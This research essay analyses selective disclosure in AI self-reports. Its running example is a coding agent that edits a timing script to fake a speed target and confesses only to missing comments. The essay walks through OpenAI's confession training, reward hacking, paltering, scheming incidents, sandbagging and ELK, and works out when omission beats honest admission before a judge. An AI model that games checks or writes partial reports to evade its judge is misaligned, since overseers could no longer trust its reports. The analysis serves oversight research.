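# Selective Disclosure of Minor Exploits in AI Self-Reports

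## How models are trained to report their own misbehavior, and what a partial report is

In AI research, selective disclosure occurs when a model admits a minor fault but leaves out a more serious one. The problem arises because researchers have begun to train language models to report their own misbehavior and to reward them for doing so honestly. A short list of true admissions can look honest to the scorer even if it omits the most serious fault.

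In an invented case, an engineer asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to make a slow route-planning program finish in under two seconds. A script in the project times the program and prints the result. The project's style guide requires every new function to have a comment explaining its purpose. The agent gets the running time down to five seconds but no further. It then edits the timing script to start the clock after the slowest part of the work, and the script prints 1.8 seconds. It also adds two functions without comments. When the engineer asks whether it broke any rules, the agent answers that two new functions lack the required comments and that the timing script prints 1.8 seconds. Both statements are true, but the agent doesn't mention that it edited the timing script, so the engineer writes the comments and ships a program that still takes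 five seconds.

### Rewards, exploits and the wish for self-reports

Developers shape much of a modern model's behavior through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a set of software tests, a person or another language model. In every case, it measures something close to, but not exactly, what the developer wants. An exploit, or reward hack, is a way of getting a high score on a task without doing what the task intended. For example, if a grader judges a program's speed by the time it prints, a model can score well by starting the clock later instead of making the program faster.

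OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), which introduced the company's confession method, attributes such misbehavior to a single reward that combines correctness, helpfulness, safety and user preference. This mixture can lead a model to behave in ways nobody intended. Some data sets, for example, reward a confident guess more than an honest admission of uncertainty.

Current models differ widely in how often they use exploits. The security start-up Gray Swan tested them in 25 scenarios, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even a model with a low rate can behave much like the agent in the invented case. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026)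 asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to speed up a program, and the model did an unusual amount of its work outside the function that the test timed. These results come from a couple of days of work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

A developer can penalize an exploit only after finding it, and a good exploit is hard to find because its output looks like good work. The model is better placed than the grader to identify the exploit because it has the whole episode in its context, including any edit it made to the timing script. If the model reported that edit, the developer could fix the training task and monitor models already in use more closely.

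The agent's ordinary closing message is a poor place to look for a report of misbehavior, because the grader scores that message as part of the answer and admitting failure there can lower the model's reward.

### The confession method

OpenAI's remedy is a second output called a confession, in which the model reports on its own behavior. The developer requests the confession after the main answer and rewards it only for honesty. OpenAI trained a version of its GPT‑5 Thinking model to produce confessions.

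1. The model gives its main answer, and the usual grader scores it on the usual mixture of qualities.
2. A system message, which is an instruction from the developer and not from the user, asks for a report on that answer.
3. The report begins with a list of objectives: every instruction and constraint that the answer should have satisfied, whether someone stated it or the context implied it.
4. Each objective gets a verdict, complied or did not comply, with the reasons.
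5. A further list covers uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgment calls that came up during the work.
6. A separate reward model, the judge, scores the report and nothing else.

OpenAI illustrates this with a writing task. A user asks for a letter from a famous chef who is trying a new sport, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model does not count reliably, so it writes sentences of roughly the right length and adds "(12)" or "(18)" after each, which can fool a grader that also counts badly. In its confession, the model marks the objective of describing the sport as met and the alternating word counts as failed, explaining that the first sentence does not appear to have 12 words.

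A full confession about the route-planning program would list at least three objectives: the program should finish in under two seconds, new functions should have comments, and the measurement should stay as the engineer left it. Nobody stated the last objective, but anyone would expect it. The confession would also report that the agent met none of the three. The agent might list as an uncertainty whether preparatory work should count toward the running time at all.

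The judge scores the report on how complete its list of objectives is, how accurate its verdicts are, and how well it covers the uncertainties. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so an agent that tampered with the clock keeps whatever reward it earned for the 1.8-second result and can earn more by admitting the tampering. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the arrangement to an anonymous tip line where culprits can turn themselves in and still keep the proceeds.

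The judge has no answer key, because in most real tasks nobody knows for certain whether the model broke a rule. If somebody did, the developer could penalize the violation directly. Because the judge doesn't need known answers, OpenAI can mix confession training into all of its ordinary training tasks instead of a few specially built traps. Other methods rely more on known answers. *Self-report fine-tuning*, one of several approaches that *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews, teaches models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, where the trainers can check whether the model made one. *Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter into a small set of add-on weights that stays switched off while the model does its main work, so that training the reporter cannot change how the model performs.

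Barak and colleagues accept that a model might fool the judge, but they hypothesize that telling the truth is easier than building an elaborate lie. A model that hacked a test can simply show how it did so, whereas a false story has to hold together under inspection. OpenAI describes this as a key assumption of the method. The assumption is reasonable, but it only compares a full confession with a fabrication. The coding agent's two true sentences are a partial report, which takes less effort than either. Whether a partial report also receives as much reward depends on how often the judge notices what was left out.

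The word "completeness" in the judge's instructions refers to the list of objectives, not the list of violations, so it offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose the agent lists "the timing script should print less than two seconds" and marks it as met, then lists the rule about comments and marks it as failed. Both verdicts are correct. To object, the judge has to think of an objective the agent never listed (not altering the clock) and then find out that the agent failed it.

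### Accurate but incomplete

A partial report is a self-report that is accurate in what it states but omits at least one violation the model could have reported. It becomes selective disclosure when the omitted part is the more serious one and is missing because omitting it leads to a higher reward, whatever the model may have intended.

Two measures keep this straight. The accuracy of a report is the share of its statements that are true; its completeness is the share of the actual violations that it contains. The coding agent made two statements, both true, so its accuracy is 2/2. It committed two violations, one of the rule about comments and one in editing the clock, and reported only the first, so its completeness is 1/2. A judge who goes through the answer line by line will open the files, see that the comments are missing, run the script, see 1.8 seconds, and find no fault with the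 report. No amount of care in checking the sentences will turn up the edit to the clock, because no sentence is about it. (A plain count of violations can flatter a report, too. Had the agent broken eight more style rules and admitted all nine breaches, its completeness would be 9/10, with the clock still unmentioned.)

Paltering is misleading people with true statements. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that praises a fund's strong past returns and omits its high risks. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) found the same behavior in coding agents. In its tasks, one of five tests contradicted the specification, so no correct program could pass them all. Some agents violated the specification to pass every test, then reported that all tests passed. Ozer and Nti observe that this report is not false in the narrow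 sense, but deceives by what it leaves out.

Unlike an omission, a flat denial such as "I did not change the timing script" is a false statement that anyone with the file's history can refute. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for agents that reviewed sets of files. They recorded an overclaim if an agent skipped files but claimed to have read them all, and an omission if it skipped files, made no such claim and never mentioned the gap. They assigned both labels by comparing the report with the log of what the agent opened, so neither requires a guess about intent.

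An honest oversight is harder to separate from a partial report, because the difference lies in what the model knew. If the clock had started late because of a bug that the agent never noticed, its report would read exactly the same, but the agent would have had nothing to add. Researchers therefore have to look outside the report for evidence of what the model knew. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that broke workplace rules to finish a job. They checked whether the text of the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it acted, and whether the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning. The agent had written it down in 87 of 98 violations that a judge model examined. Such evidence shows that the agent knew the rule, but it does not quite prove that the agent still connected the rule with its own conduct when it wrote the report.

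An admission can also be so vague that it tells the reader almost nothing. In one of Ozer and Nti's tasks, a faulty test expected 100°C to convert to 210°F (the right answer is 212). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a special case to satisfy the test and told the user that the program preserved a "calibration expectation." A reader who knew to look for the special case could find it in the report, but the report didn't disclose that it broke the specification. A sensible rule would count a violation as reported only if a reader could learn from the report both what the model did and that doing it broke a rule. Of 467 cheating episodes, Ozer and Nti counted 142 with a clear explanation and 259 with at least some disclosure, so the reporting rate depends heavily on where one draws this line.

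Barak and colleagues sort confessions more finely, by whether they link the bad behavior to a failed objective, mention it elsewhere in the report, claim to be unsure whether it happened, omit it, or deny it. This scheme captures vagueness well but is less suited to partial reports. Each test checks for one particular kind of bad behavior, so a confession that admits only a lesser fault is classed as omitting the behavior, just like one that admits nothing.

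### Planned and trained-in omission

A model can produce the coding agent's report in two ways. It may plan the omission, meaning that it internally represents the edited clock as something that would count against it and leaves it out for that reason. Or training may have produced the habit without any plan. If some confessions early in training happen to mention only small faults, and a judge who misses the gap scores them well, training makes such confessions more common. The model doesn't need to represent the missing item as something to hide for this to happen.

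Calculating the rewards can show that partial reports earn a higher reward, but only training runs can show that models respond by writing more of them. A partial report reads the same whether or not the model wrote it that way on purpose, so showing intent requires evidence about the model's reasoning at the time.

Ordinary training can teach models misleading habits that no developer intended. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards models for winning people's approval, made them better at convincing people that their answers were right but no better at the tasks. Liang and colleagues studied shopping assistants that had private information about the products. When that information showed that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, a small model, Llama-3-8b, claimed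 the product had it in 11.8 percent of cases before this kind of training and 67.9 percent afterwards. They conclude that the model became less committed to reporting the facts, but not much more confused about them. Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, also became more frequent. However, these rewards favored pleasing people, while a confession reward is meant to favor honesty, so the parallel holds only to the extent that the judge makes mistakes.

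Planned concealment is part of what researchers mean by scheming. Under the definition in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, a scheming agent tries to hide its misalignment, which most other kinds of failure don't involve. Some real incidents suggest this kind of concealment. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of troubling conduct by its models, including hidden mistakes and made-up data (Constantin, 2026, *Not solved*). 李 gives the details in *当AI开始"撒谎"，OpenAI披露旗舰模型六起"异常行为"*, written for a Chinese financial news site. One model could not find the figures it needed, invented plausible historical values, and didn't disclose this until someone asked directly. That silence may or may not have been planned. Another model, while writing a summary, added an instruction to itself to conceal errors and misalignment from the user, which is hard to read as anything but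 a plan, whatever in its training caused it.

OpenAI found almost no selective disclosure in its confession experiments. When the model failed to confess, it had nearly always misread an ambiguous instruction or failed to detect its mistake.

The right remedy depends on this distinction. If a careless judge has trained the omission in, a more careful judge should be able to train it out. If the model plans what to omit, penalizing the omissions that the judge catches might make the model honest, or might teach it to omit things in ways that are harder to catch. OpenAI raises the same difficulty about training against scheming in general, which may remove the behavior or teach the model to scheme better, and it is not obvious how a tester would tell which had happened.

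## Why admitting only a small violation can pay

Leaving a violation out of a confession can earn more reward than admitting it, because the judge can miss an omission and can also misunderstand or disbelieve a true admission. If the judge is more likely to reject a true admission than to notice an omission, and both reduce the model's reward equally, leaving the violation out earns more on average.

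In January 2026, Barak, Wu and colleagues posted a defense of confessions on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. A commenter, who said they hadn't thought the matter through carefully, asked how strong the incentive was to reveal complicated tampering instead of pointing out a few small issues. If the judge hasn't noticed the tampering, the objectives, verdicts and uncertainties it scores all look complete in a report of only small issues, so that report gets the maximum score. The commenter then supposed that the judge has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the tampering and a 5 percent chance of failing to understand an explanation of it. On those figures, the best policy is not to reveal the tampering.

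### The condition

Suppose that a confession scores 1 when the judge finds nothing wrong with it, and that the model has committed one violation.

- If the model leaves the violation out, the judge notices with probability d (the detection probability) and takes L off the score. The expected score is 1 − dL.
- If the model admits the violation, the judge rejects the admission with probability u (the rejection probability) and takes K off the score. The expected score is 1 − uK.

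Omission earns more whenever

dL < uK.

The commenter gave no values for L and K. The simplest choice is to assume that either outcome loses the whole score, so L = K = 1. Omitting the tampering then earns 1 − 0.001 = 0.999 on average, and admitting it earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Over a thousand such confessions, a model would lose the score on average once if it always omitted the tampering and 50 times if it always admitted it.

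When L and K are equal they cancel, and the condition is simply that d is smaller than u. Other values of d and u give different answers:

| Detection probability (d) | Rejection probability (u) | Score for omitting | Score for admitting | Which earns more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.999 | 0.95 | Omitting |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.999 | 0.9995 | Admitting, barely |
| 5% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 | Neither |
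| 20% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.95 | Admitting |
| 20% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.60 | Omitting |

A judge that catches only one omission in five still makes honesty the better policy if it accepts 95 percent of true admissions, but not if it rejects 40 percent of them. A developer can therefore improve the incentive by making the judge better at detecting omissions or better at following explanations. If the judge detects only 0.1 percent of omissions, though, relying on the second method is very demanding, because the judge would have to accept more than 999 of every 1,000 true admissions for honesty to be the better policy.

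The threshold changes when the penalties are unequal. On the commenter's probabilities, the penalty for a noticed omission would have to be more than 50 times the penalty for a rejected admission before honesty was the better strategy, and some proposed remedies change these amounts. Belaire, another participant in the discussion, asked whether the judge gives partial credit, for example when a model admits half its errors. Partial credit would change L and K but wouldn't remove the problem, because a judge that detects only one of two violations will treat a report of one as complete and give it full marks instead of half.

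If the judge already considers a report complete, another admission can't raise the score above its maximum of 1, but it can lower the score if the judge misunderstands it. The model's only benefit from the admission is protection in case the judge would have noticed the violation anyway, which is a very small benefit when the judge is very unlikely to notice.

Training could produce these omissions without the model calculating or planning anything, in which case the values of d and u that matter are the judge's actual error rates. A model that plans its omissions would instead rely on its own estimates of d and u, which could be badly wrong. The incentive may also have no effect if the model never writes a partial report, since training can only strengthen behavior that the model sometimes tries. The commenter noted that the same problem could affect honesty, because a model may never try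 a kind of confession that no human would have written, even if the judge would have accepted it.

### OpenAI's argument that honesty is easier

Barak and colleagues claim that honesty is the "path of least resistance", meaning the easiest way to get a high confession reward. They don't assume that the judge is hard to fool. They point out that OpenAI wouldn't need confessions if it had a judge that no model could fool.

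In one example, a model is given a hard programming task. It has a 10 percent chance of writing a solution that passes the tests honestly and a 50 percent chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward on the main answer. The odds are different for the confession, because showing how the tests were cheated is easy. If a false confession would fool the judge half the time, an honest one earns more as long as the judge can verify it more than half the time.

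These figures fit the condition above. If dishonest confessions fool the judge half the time and the judge verifies honest ones more than half the time, the detection probability is 50 percent and the rejection probability is below 50 percent. With equal penalties, d is larger than u and admitting is the better choice. The commenter's judge misses the tampering 99.9 percent of the time, so an honest confession would have to succeed more than 99.9 percent of the time to do better. OpenAI and the commenter agree on the arithmetic but disagree about which numbers are realistic. Both chose their numbers for illustration and did not measure them.

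Barak and colleagues also give a reason to expect u to be low. Checking one fault that the model has pointed out is easier than searching a whole answer for every possible fault. A model that cheated deliberately can show the judge the line of code that recognizes the test. They expect checking to be easiest for the most blatant misbehavior, which would make the worst violations the safest to admit.

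That is plausible for a program that checks whether it is being tested and prints the expected answer, but less plausible for violations that are serious because they are hard to recognize.

### The word-count experiment

OpenAI tested its argument by deliberately training a model against a weak judge. The tasks specified the number of words in each sentence, as in the chef's letter. The judge, which was bad at counting, scored both the main answers and the confessions.

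The model soon found the exploit described earlier, putting false word counts in brackets. Wu, one of the post's authors, says the judge's accuracy on answers that broke the word limits started at around 50 percent and fell as training went on. Meanwhile, the share of these answers in which the model confessed to the failure rose to nearly 100 percent.

So a model can learn to cheat a judge in its answers while learning to confess truthfully to the same judge. This is good evidence against the simplest worry about the method, that any judge weak enough to be fooled by a model's answers will also be fooled by its confessions.

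The condition helps explain the result. If the judge detected unconfessed miscounts about as often as it detected miscounts when scoring the answers, the detection probability d was somewhat below 50 percent. The rejection probability u was probably far lower, because a confession that the first sentence doesn't have the required 12 words leaves the judge only one sentence to count. If, for illustration, d were 40 percent and u were 2 percent, omitting the failure would earn 0.60 and admitting it would earn 0.98.

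The experiment also gave the model little opportunity to write a partial report. The user had stated the word limits in the request, and a confession has to list every instruction, so a judge could notice that the limits were missing just by rereading the request. Realistically, the model had to list the limits and either admit failing to meet them or falsely claim success. The coding agent could also leave the unstated objective about the clock off its list.

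The cause of the improvement is also unclear. Wu acknowledges that OpenAI didn't run a comparison in which the model learned the same exploit without confession training, but expects that confession accuracy would have been much lower. The other researcher in that exchange suspected that it might have risen anyway, because a model that has learned to cheat in a certain way may also become better at recognizing that kind of cheating. Wu also allows that the early confessions may have been careless rather than dishonest, and that training may have taught the model to count more thoroughly before it confessed. In that case, the rise to nearly 100 percent would be just as useful to a developer, but it would be weaker evidence that the reward can overcome a wish or habit to conceal.

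### Why subtle tampering is different

A judge can check whether a sentence has 12 words by counting them, but many kinds of tampering have no such test. Suppose the coding agent confesses that it started the clock after the program had loaded and prepared the map. A judge might reason that programmers often leave preparation out of a timing, conclude that the agent was wrong to say it had failed, and mark a true admission as inaccurate.

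Sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, is even harder to prove. A model that gave wrong answers on purpose can point to those answers, but they look the same as honest mistakes. Its only other evidence is its own account of why it gave them. Subtlety therefore affects both sides of the condition by lowering the chance that the judge notices an omission and raising the chance that the judge doesn't believe an admission.

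Barak and colleagues partly answered this in their discussion by noting that a confession can raise an issue without settling it. In their example, it's hard to tell whether the model should have refused a request under a safety policy, but it should obviously mention that the question came up, and training could make this a habit. The coding agent could likewise list, among its uncertainties, that the clock starts after the preparation and that the engineer may not want this. The judge can then read the script to confirm when the clock starts, without deciding whether this was a violation.

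This probably lowers the rejection probability substantially for actions that leave a trace in a file. It helps less with sandbagging, where the model's reason for acting needs confirming. It also makes it easier to mention a serious violation so mildly that a reader passes over it, as with the "calibration expectation" that Ozer and Nti found in a report by GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How well the model can predict the judge

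The values of d and u differ between violations. A model can exploit these differences only if it can detect them.

Suppose a model has ten kinds of exploit available. The judge always detects two of them, never detects the other eight, and rejects 5 percent of true admissions of any kind. A model that can identify those two will admit them and omit the rest. A model that can't identify them faces a 20 percent chance of being caught whichever exploit it omits. Since this is higher than the 5 percent chance of having a true admission rejected, it does best by admitting all ten. The judge is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from whether the model can identify which exploits the judge detects.

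Roger reached a similar result in *Open consultancy* (2024). In open consultancy, an expert model that may be untrustworthy chooses which answer to a question it will defend, and training rewards it for convincing a judge who knows less than it does. In one of Roger's simplified cases, the expert supports its answer with quotations from a large collection of texts, but the judge reads only Spanish. A Spanish quotation that supports the right answer fully convinces the judge, and any other quotation leaves the judge undecided. The expert doesn't know about this limitation, so it can't predict when the judge will recognize the truth. Since the judge sometimes does, the expert's best policy is to defend the right answer every time.

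Roger's argument depends on the truth being easier to argue for on average. It fails if a model can defend wrong answers as effectively as right ones. Similarly, the argument for confessions fails if a model can make a partial report look as good as a full one and can detect when it has done so.

One reply to the objection on LessWrong relied on the same idea. According to the reply, a model that predicted the judge perfectly might learn to say whatever it could get away with, but coming clean was safer for any other model. That claim is too strong, because a model can benefit from omission without perfect predictions. If the judge rejects 5 percent of true admissions and the penalties are equal, omission is safer whenever it goes unnoticed more than 95 percent of the time. The reply is right only where the judge almost never rejects a true admission, though it also says that disbelief is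 highly unlikely when the model can supply evidence.

Uncertainty about the judge is therefore a real protection, but it weakens as the model writes many confessions for similar judges during training. Training will tend to preserve habits that suit what these judges notice, even if the model never explicitly predicts their judgments.

### Which violations a model would admit

A model with several violations to report faces the condition once for each of them, as the coding agent does with its missing comments and its edited timing script. Suppose the judge has a 90 percent chance of noticing unreported missing comments, because it can see them in the files, and a 1 percent chance of rejecting an admission about them. For the clock, take the LessWrong commenter's figures of 0.1 percent and 5 percent. If the confession scores 1 when the judge finds no fault in it and 0 otherwise, and if the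 judge's mistakes are independent of each other, the agent's four possible reports have these expected scores:

| What the agent admits | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 × 0.999 | 0.100 |
| The missing comments only | 0.99 × 0.999 | 0.989 |
| The edited clock only | 0.10 × 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Both | 0.99 × 0.95 | 0.941 |

The report that misled the engineer gets the highest reward. Full disclosure gets slightly less, and silence gets far less. In this example, the confession reward gives the agent a strong reason to admit something and a weaker reason to leave out the rest.

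The violations worth admitting are those that the judge would probably find anyway and can easily confirm, such as missing comments, a wrong file name or an answer that runs over a length limit. Admitting them usually doesn't lead anyone to question the main result. An engineer who learns only about the missing comments will write them and keep the 1.8 seconds, but would discard that figure after learning about the clock.

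The condition doesn't depend on how serious a violation is, unless the judge bases its penalties on seriousness. A model responding only to the reward would admit a grave but obvious violation and omit a trivial one that was hard to explain. When the serious violations are also the obscure ones, a partial report becomes selective disclosure that leaves out the worst part. Barak and colleagues expect the opposite for blatant cheating, and they may well be right. But an exploit that earned reward on the main task has already got past one grader. If the confession judge tends to miss the same things, it is more likely to miss such an exploit than an average one.

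Admitting a small violation scores better than silence mainly because the model would have lost most of its score if it had left that violation unmentioned. The admission may also make the judge less likely to notice the larger violation. A report that claims perfect compliance on a hard task can look suspicious, and a judge that expects to find some fault may stop looking once it has one. If admitting the missing comments cut the chance of the judge noticing the edited clock from 2 percent to 1 percent, it would add about 0.01 to the expected score. This effect is much smaller than the first in these examples, and it depends on how the judge treats a candid tone.

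A small admission also changes what the judge has to check. OpenAI's argument relies on a named fault being easy to verify, which it is. But a report that names one fault also implies, without stating it, that there is nothing worse. A commenter observed earlier in the LessWrong discussion that when a model presents something mostly benign as the worst thing in its work, checking that claim is as hard as checking the work itself.

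### The cost of losing an exploit

An episode is one attempt at a task and the confession that follows. The confession never reduces the reward for that episode's main answer, but it may lower the model's reward in later episodes. One participant in the discussion suggested that confessions could serve as bug reports about faulty tests and badly worded instructions to graders. Once a developer fixes the task, the exploit stops working.

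Let F stand for the reward that a model expects to lose in later episodes if the developer learns of the exploit. The developer learns of it when the judge notices an omission, which happens with probability d, or when the judge accepts an admission, which happens with probability 1 − u. Omission then pays when

dL + dF < uK + (1 − u)F.

With the judge that notices 20 percent of omissions and rejects 5 percent of admissions, honesty earns 0.95 and omission earns 0.80 when only the confession score counts. When the exploit's future value, F, also counts, omission earns more if F is greater than 0.2, a fifth of what a perfect confession earns. An exploit that works on many tasks could easily be worth more than that.

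This applies only to a model that gives weight to outcomes in later episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a confession according to that confession's score, without counting what the same exploit might earn later. A habit that training produced without any planning by the model would therefore not reflect F. A model that left an exploit out of its confession to keep using it would be planning across episodes, which is close to what researchers mean by scheming.

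Even without any such plan, if a developer fixes every exploit the model confesses to, the exploits left in the training tasks will increasingly be ones the model doesn't report. The developer would see fewer and fewer admissions and might conclude that the model had stopped cheating.

A model that is confident it's no longer in training doesn't expect to lose any confession score, so L and K drop out and only F remains. If the model values the exploit, leaving it out of the confession is the better choice whenever d and u add up to less than 100 percent, which is true of almost any usable judge. The LessWrong commenter thought such confidence might not be uncommon, particularly in the rare, high-stakes cases that developers would most like confessions to catch.

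Barak and colleagues replied that a model might never make this kind of calculation. They think training could make truthful confession a reflex, just as a model could learn to always write an exclamation mark after the word "apple", and that even a far more capable model might be unable to suppress it. Such a model might instead try to make its later confession inaccurate by adding material to its context. They say nobody yet knows how to prevent this, but they would consider it significant progress if models had to do this in order to cheat.

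## When a grader cannot tell a partial report from a complete one

A judge can confirm an admitted violation by checking that violation alone, but to confirm that a report is complete, the judge has to check everything else the agent did. If the coding agent says it broke only the rule about comments, the judge has to check every edit and command for violations of any other rule, including unwritten ones.

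A judge has no easy and reliable way to check the implied claim that nothing in the work is worse, even though the confession may seem to have narrowed the question. If such a check existed, the developer could ask the model for the worst thing in any piece of work, check the answer, and accept the work whenever the worst thing was a missing comment. That would be an easy and reliable way to grade the work, and developers want confessions because they don't have one.

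Some claims of completeness are easy to check because the list of possibilities is short and the model doesn't control it. If an agent says it edited only four files, the grader can confirm this in seconds with version control, the software that records changes to a project's files. But if one of the four is the timing script, the grader still has to work out whether that edit was legitimate.

### What decides whether a judge notices an omission

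A judge will notice an omitted violation only if the material it receives contains the evidence, it examines that part of the material, and it recognizes what the evidence shows. The detection probability d is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each given that the earlier ones succeeded. If they are 50, 40 and 50 percent, d is 10 percent. Using more capable judges is one proposed remedy, but a judge that recognized every violation it looked at would raise d only to 20 percent. One that also examined everything it received would raise d to 50 percent, which is the limit because no judge can find evidence it doesn't receive.

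An independent measurement of the result is the most useful material for a grader. An engineer who timed the route-planning program with a stopwatch would find that it takes five seconds, and would know that something was wrong without reading the timing script. For most real tasks, nobody has such a measurement.

The next best evidence is a log of the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In the finished files, the timing script may look as if its clock had always started late. The log shows that the agent moved the start of the clock just after failing to get below five seconds. The chain of thought may also include the reason, but the judge in OpenAI's confession experiments didn't receive it.

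Longer episodes also lead the judge to raise more false alarms. Suppose an episode has 400 steps and the judge wrongly suspects a harmless step 1 percent of the time. It will raise about four false alarms per episode and clear only 1.8 percent of entirely honest episodes. To be usable, the judge needs a much higher threshold for suspicion, which will make it miss violations that look only slightly odd. With ten-step episodes, it could keep the original threshold and still clear 90 percent of honest ones.

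The last step, recognition, depends on both the judge's ability and the clarity of the standard. A judge that doesn't understand how a program loads its data won't see why it matters when the clock starts. A very able judge may see what the edit did and still let it pass, because the developer never said whether loading the map should count toward the running time.

Some evidence suggests that judges can do well even with limited material. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested AI research agents that had permission to cheat. A panel of language models that saw only the submitted code and the reported score missed 33 of 505 confirmed exploits, or 6.5 percent. That makes d 93.5 percent, so with equal penalties, omission would benefit the agent only if the judge also rejected more than 93.5 percent of true admissions.

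The count leaves out exploits that nobody confirmed. Language models did both the reviewing and the confirming, so both steps may have missed the same exploits. The number missed would have to be very large to change the conclusion for the average exploit. With another 100 undetected exploits, the panel would still have caught 472 of 605, or 78 percent. But d differs between kinds of exploit, and it is zero for any kind that judges never recognize.

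### Reports that predict the judge

The obvious way to learn about things a judge can't see is to ask the model. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why a model trained to answer such questions might learn to tell people what they would have concluded anyway. Researchers now use the report's title, or ELK for short, as the name for the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

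*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond and whose machinery is operated by an AI system. The system's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out actions whose predicted footage they like. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has stolen the real one.

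The footage would look perfect, but the tampering must appear somewhere in the predictor's calculations. Otherwise the predictor couldn't have predicted the camera's output once the camera stopped showing the room.

The developer therefore adds a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can't supply correct answers for the complicated cases, so the developer trains the reporter on simple ones, such as those where a weak AI runs the building and any tampering is obvious. The developer hopes that a reporter that answers easy questions correctly will also answer hard ones honestly.

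Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

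| Situation | What people believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is visibly in place | It is there | It is there | It is there |
| A thief visibly takes it | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| It is in place, but people misread the footage | It is gone | It is there | It is gone |
| Someone takes it and fakes the footage perfectly | It is there | It is gone | It is there |

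Training scores the reporter against what people believe. An honest reporter and a human simulator get the same score when people are right, so those cases don't favor honesty. When people make a mistake, the simulator scores better because it copies the mistake. The two reporters also give different answers when the footage is a perfect fake, which is the case the developer built the reporter for.

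Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training method could fail. They think it isn't obvious whether training would produce the human simulator or the other reporter. They regard the simpler answer of installing more cameras as sensible but not enough. A sufficiently capable system might defeat every camera, and they would rather avoid a world in which people need ever more sensors to guard a diamond against their own security system. Logs help a confession judge in much the same way that extra cameras help guard the vault.

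In confession training, the human simulator's counterpart is a model that lists the faults a judge would find on reading the work. Such a model would give partial reports; for the route-planning program, it would confess to the missing comments but leave out the clock.

The parallel is imperfect in a way that favors confessions. People who label SmartVault footage see only the footage, but a judge also reads the confession, which can point to the line of the script that starts the clock. An honest model can therefore get a high score for admitting something the judge had missed. But the omission condition still determines which report scores higher on average.

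A flawed grader misleads training more when its errors lean in one direction. Language models learn useful behavior even from very careless human ratings, because random scoring mistakes largely cancel out over many examples. But when a grader passes the same kind of omission every time, its errors don't cancel out, and more training reinforces the model's habit of omitting that kind of information.

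A model's starting habits also matter. Training mostly strengthens tendencies a model already has, so a model that starts with a strong habit of honest reporting might keep it despite some bad scores. On the other hand, a language model starts with vast practice at predicting what a person would write about a text and very little at describing its own internal calculations. Both arguments are plausible, but neither measures how strong these habits are in any actual model.

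The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a later contest for solutions, include a proposal that could help a tester tell the reporters apart. It compares a world in which the diamond is safe with one in which someone has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. The camera shows the same thing in both, so a human simulator gives the same answers. A tester could likewise compare two coding episodes that look identical to the judge, one of them with an altered clock. If the confessions never differ, the model is probably reporting what the judge can see. But the tester has to know about the alteration in advance, so this comparison can't reveal exploits that nobody has thought of.

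### Whether uncertainty about the judge keeps a model honest

Unlike an honest model, one that simulates the judge has to guess what the judge will notice. Supporters of confessions also use this difference to answer the ELK argument. They point out that no model predicts its judge perfectly and that varied training tasks make guessing even harder.

Another simplified case in *Open consultancy* lets us test this reply with numbers. The expert again chooses which answer to defend before a judge who knows less. How convincing the expert can make the right answer varies by question, following a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean ε and standard deviation σ. For the wrong answer, the mean is −ε. The right answer has a small advantage on average, but the variation between questions is much larger than that advantage.

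Suppose the expert has an estimate of how much more convincing the right answer will be, and the correlation between the estimate and the actual difference is ρ. An expert with ρ = 0 knows only the averages, and one with ρ = 1 predicts the judge perfectly. If the expert always defends whichever answer it expects to be more convincing, it defends the right one with probability

Φ(√2 × ε ÷ (ρσ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The results for an advantage of one tenth of σ, in either direction, are as follows.

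| How well the expert predicts the judge (ρ) | Defends the truth if the truth is easier to argue for | Defends the truth if the truth is harder to argue for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 39% |
| 1 | 56% | 44% |

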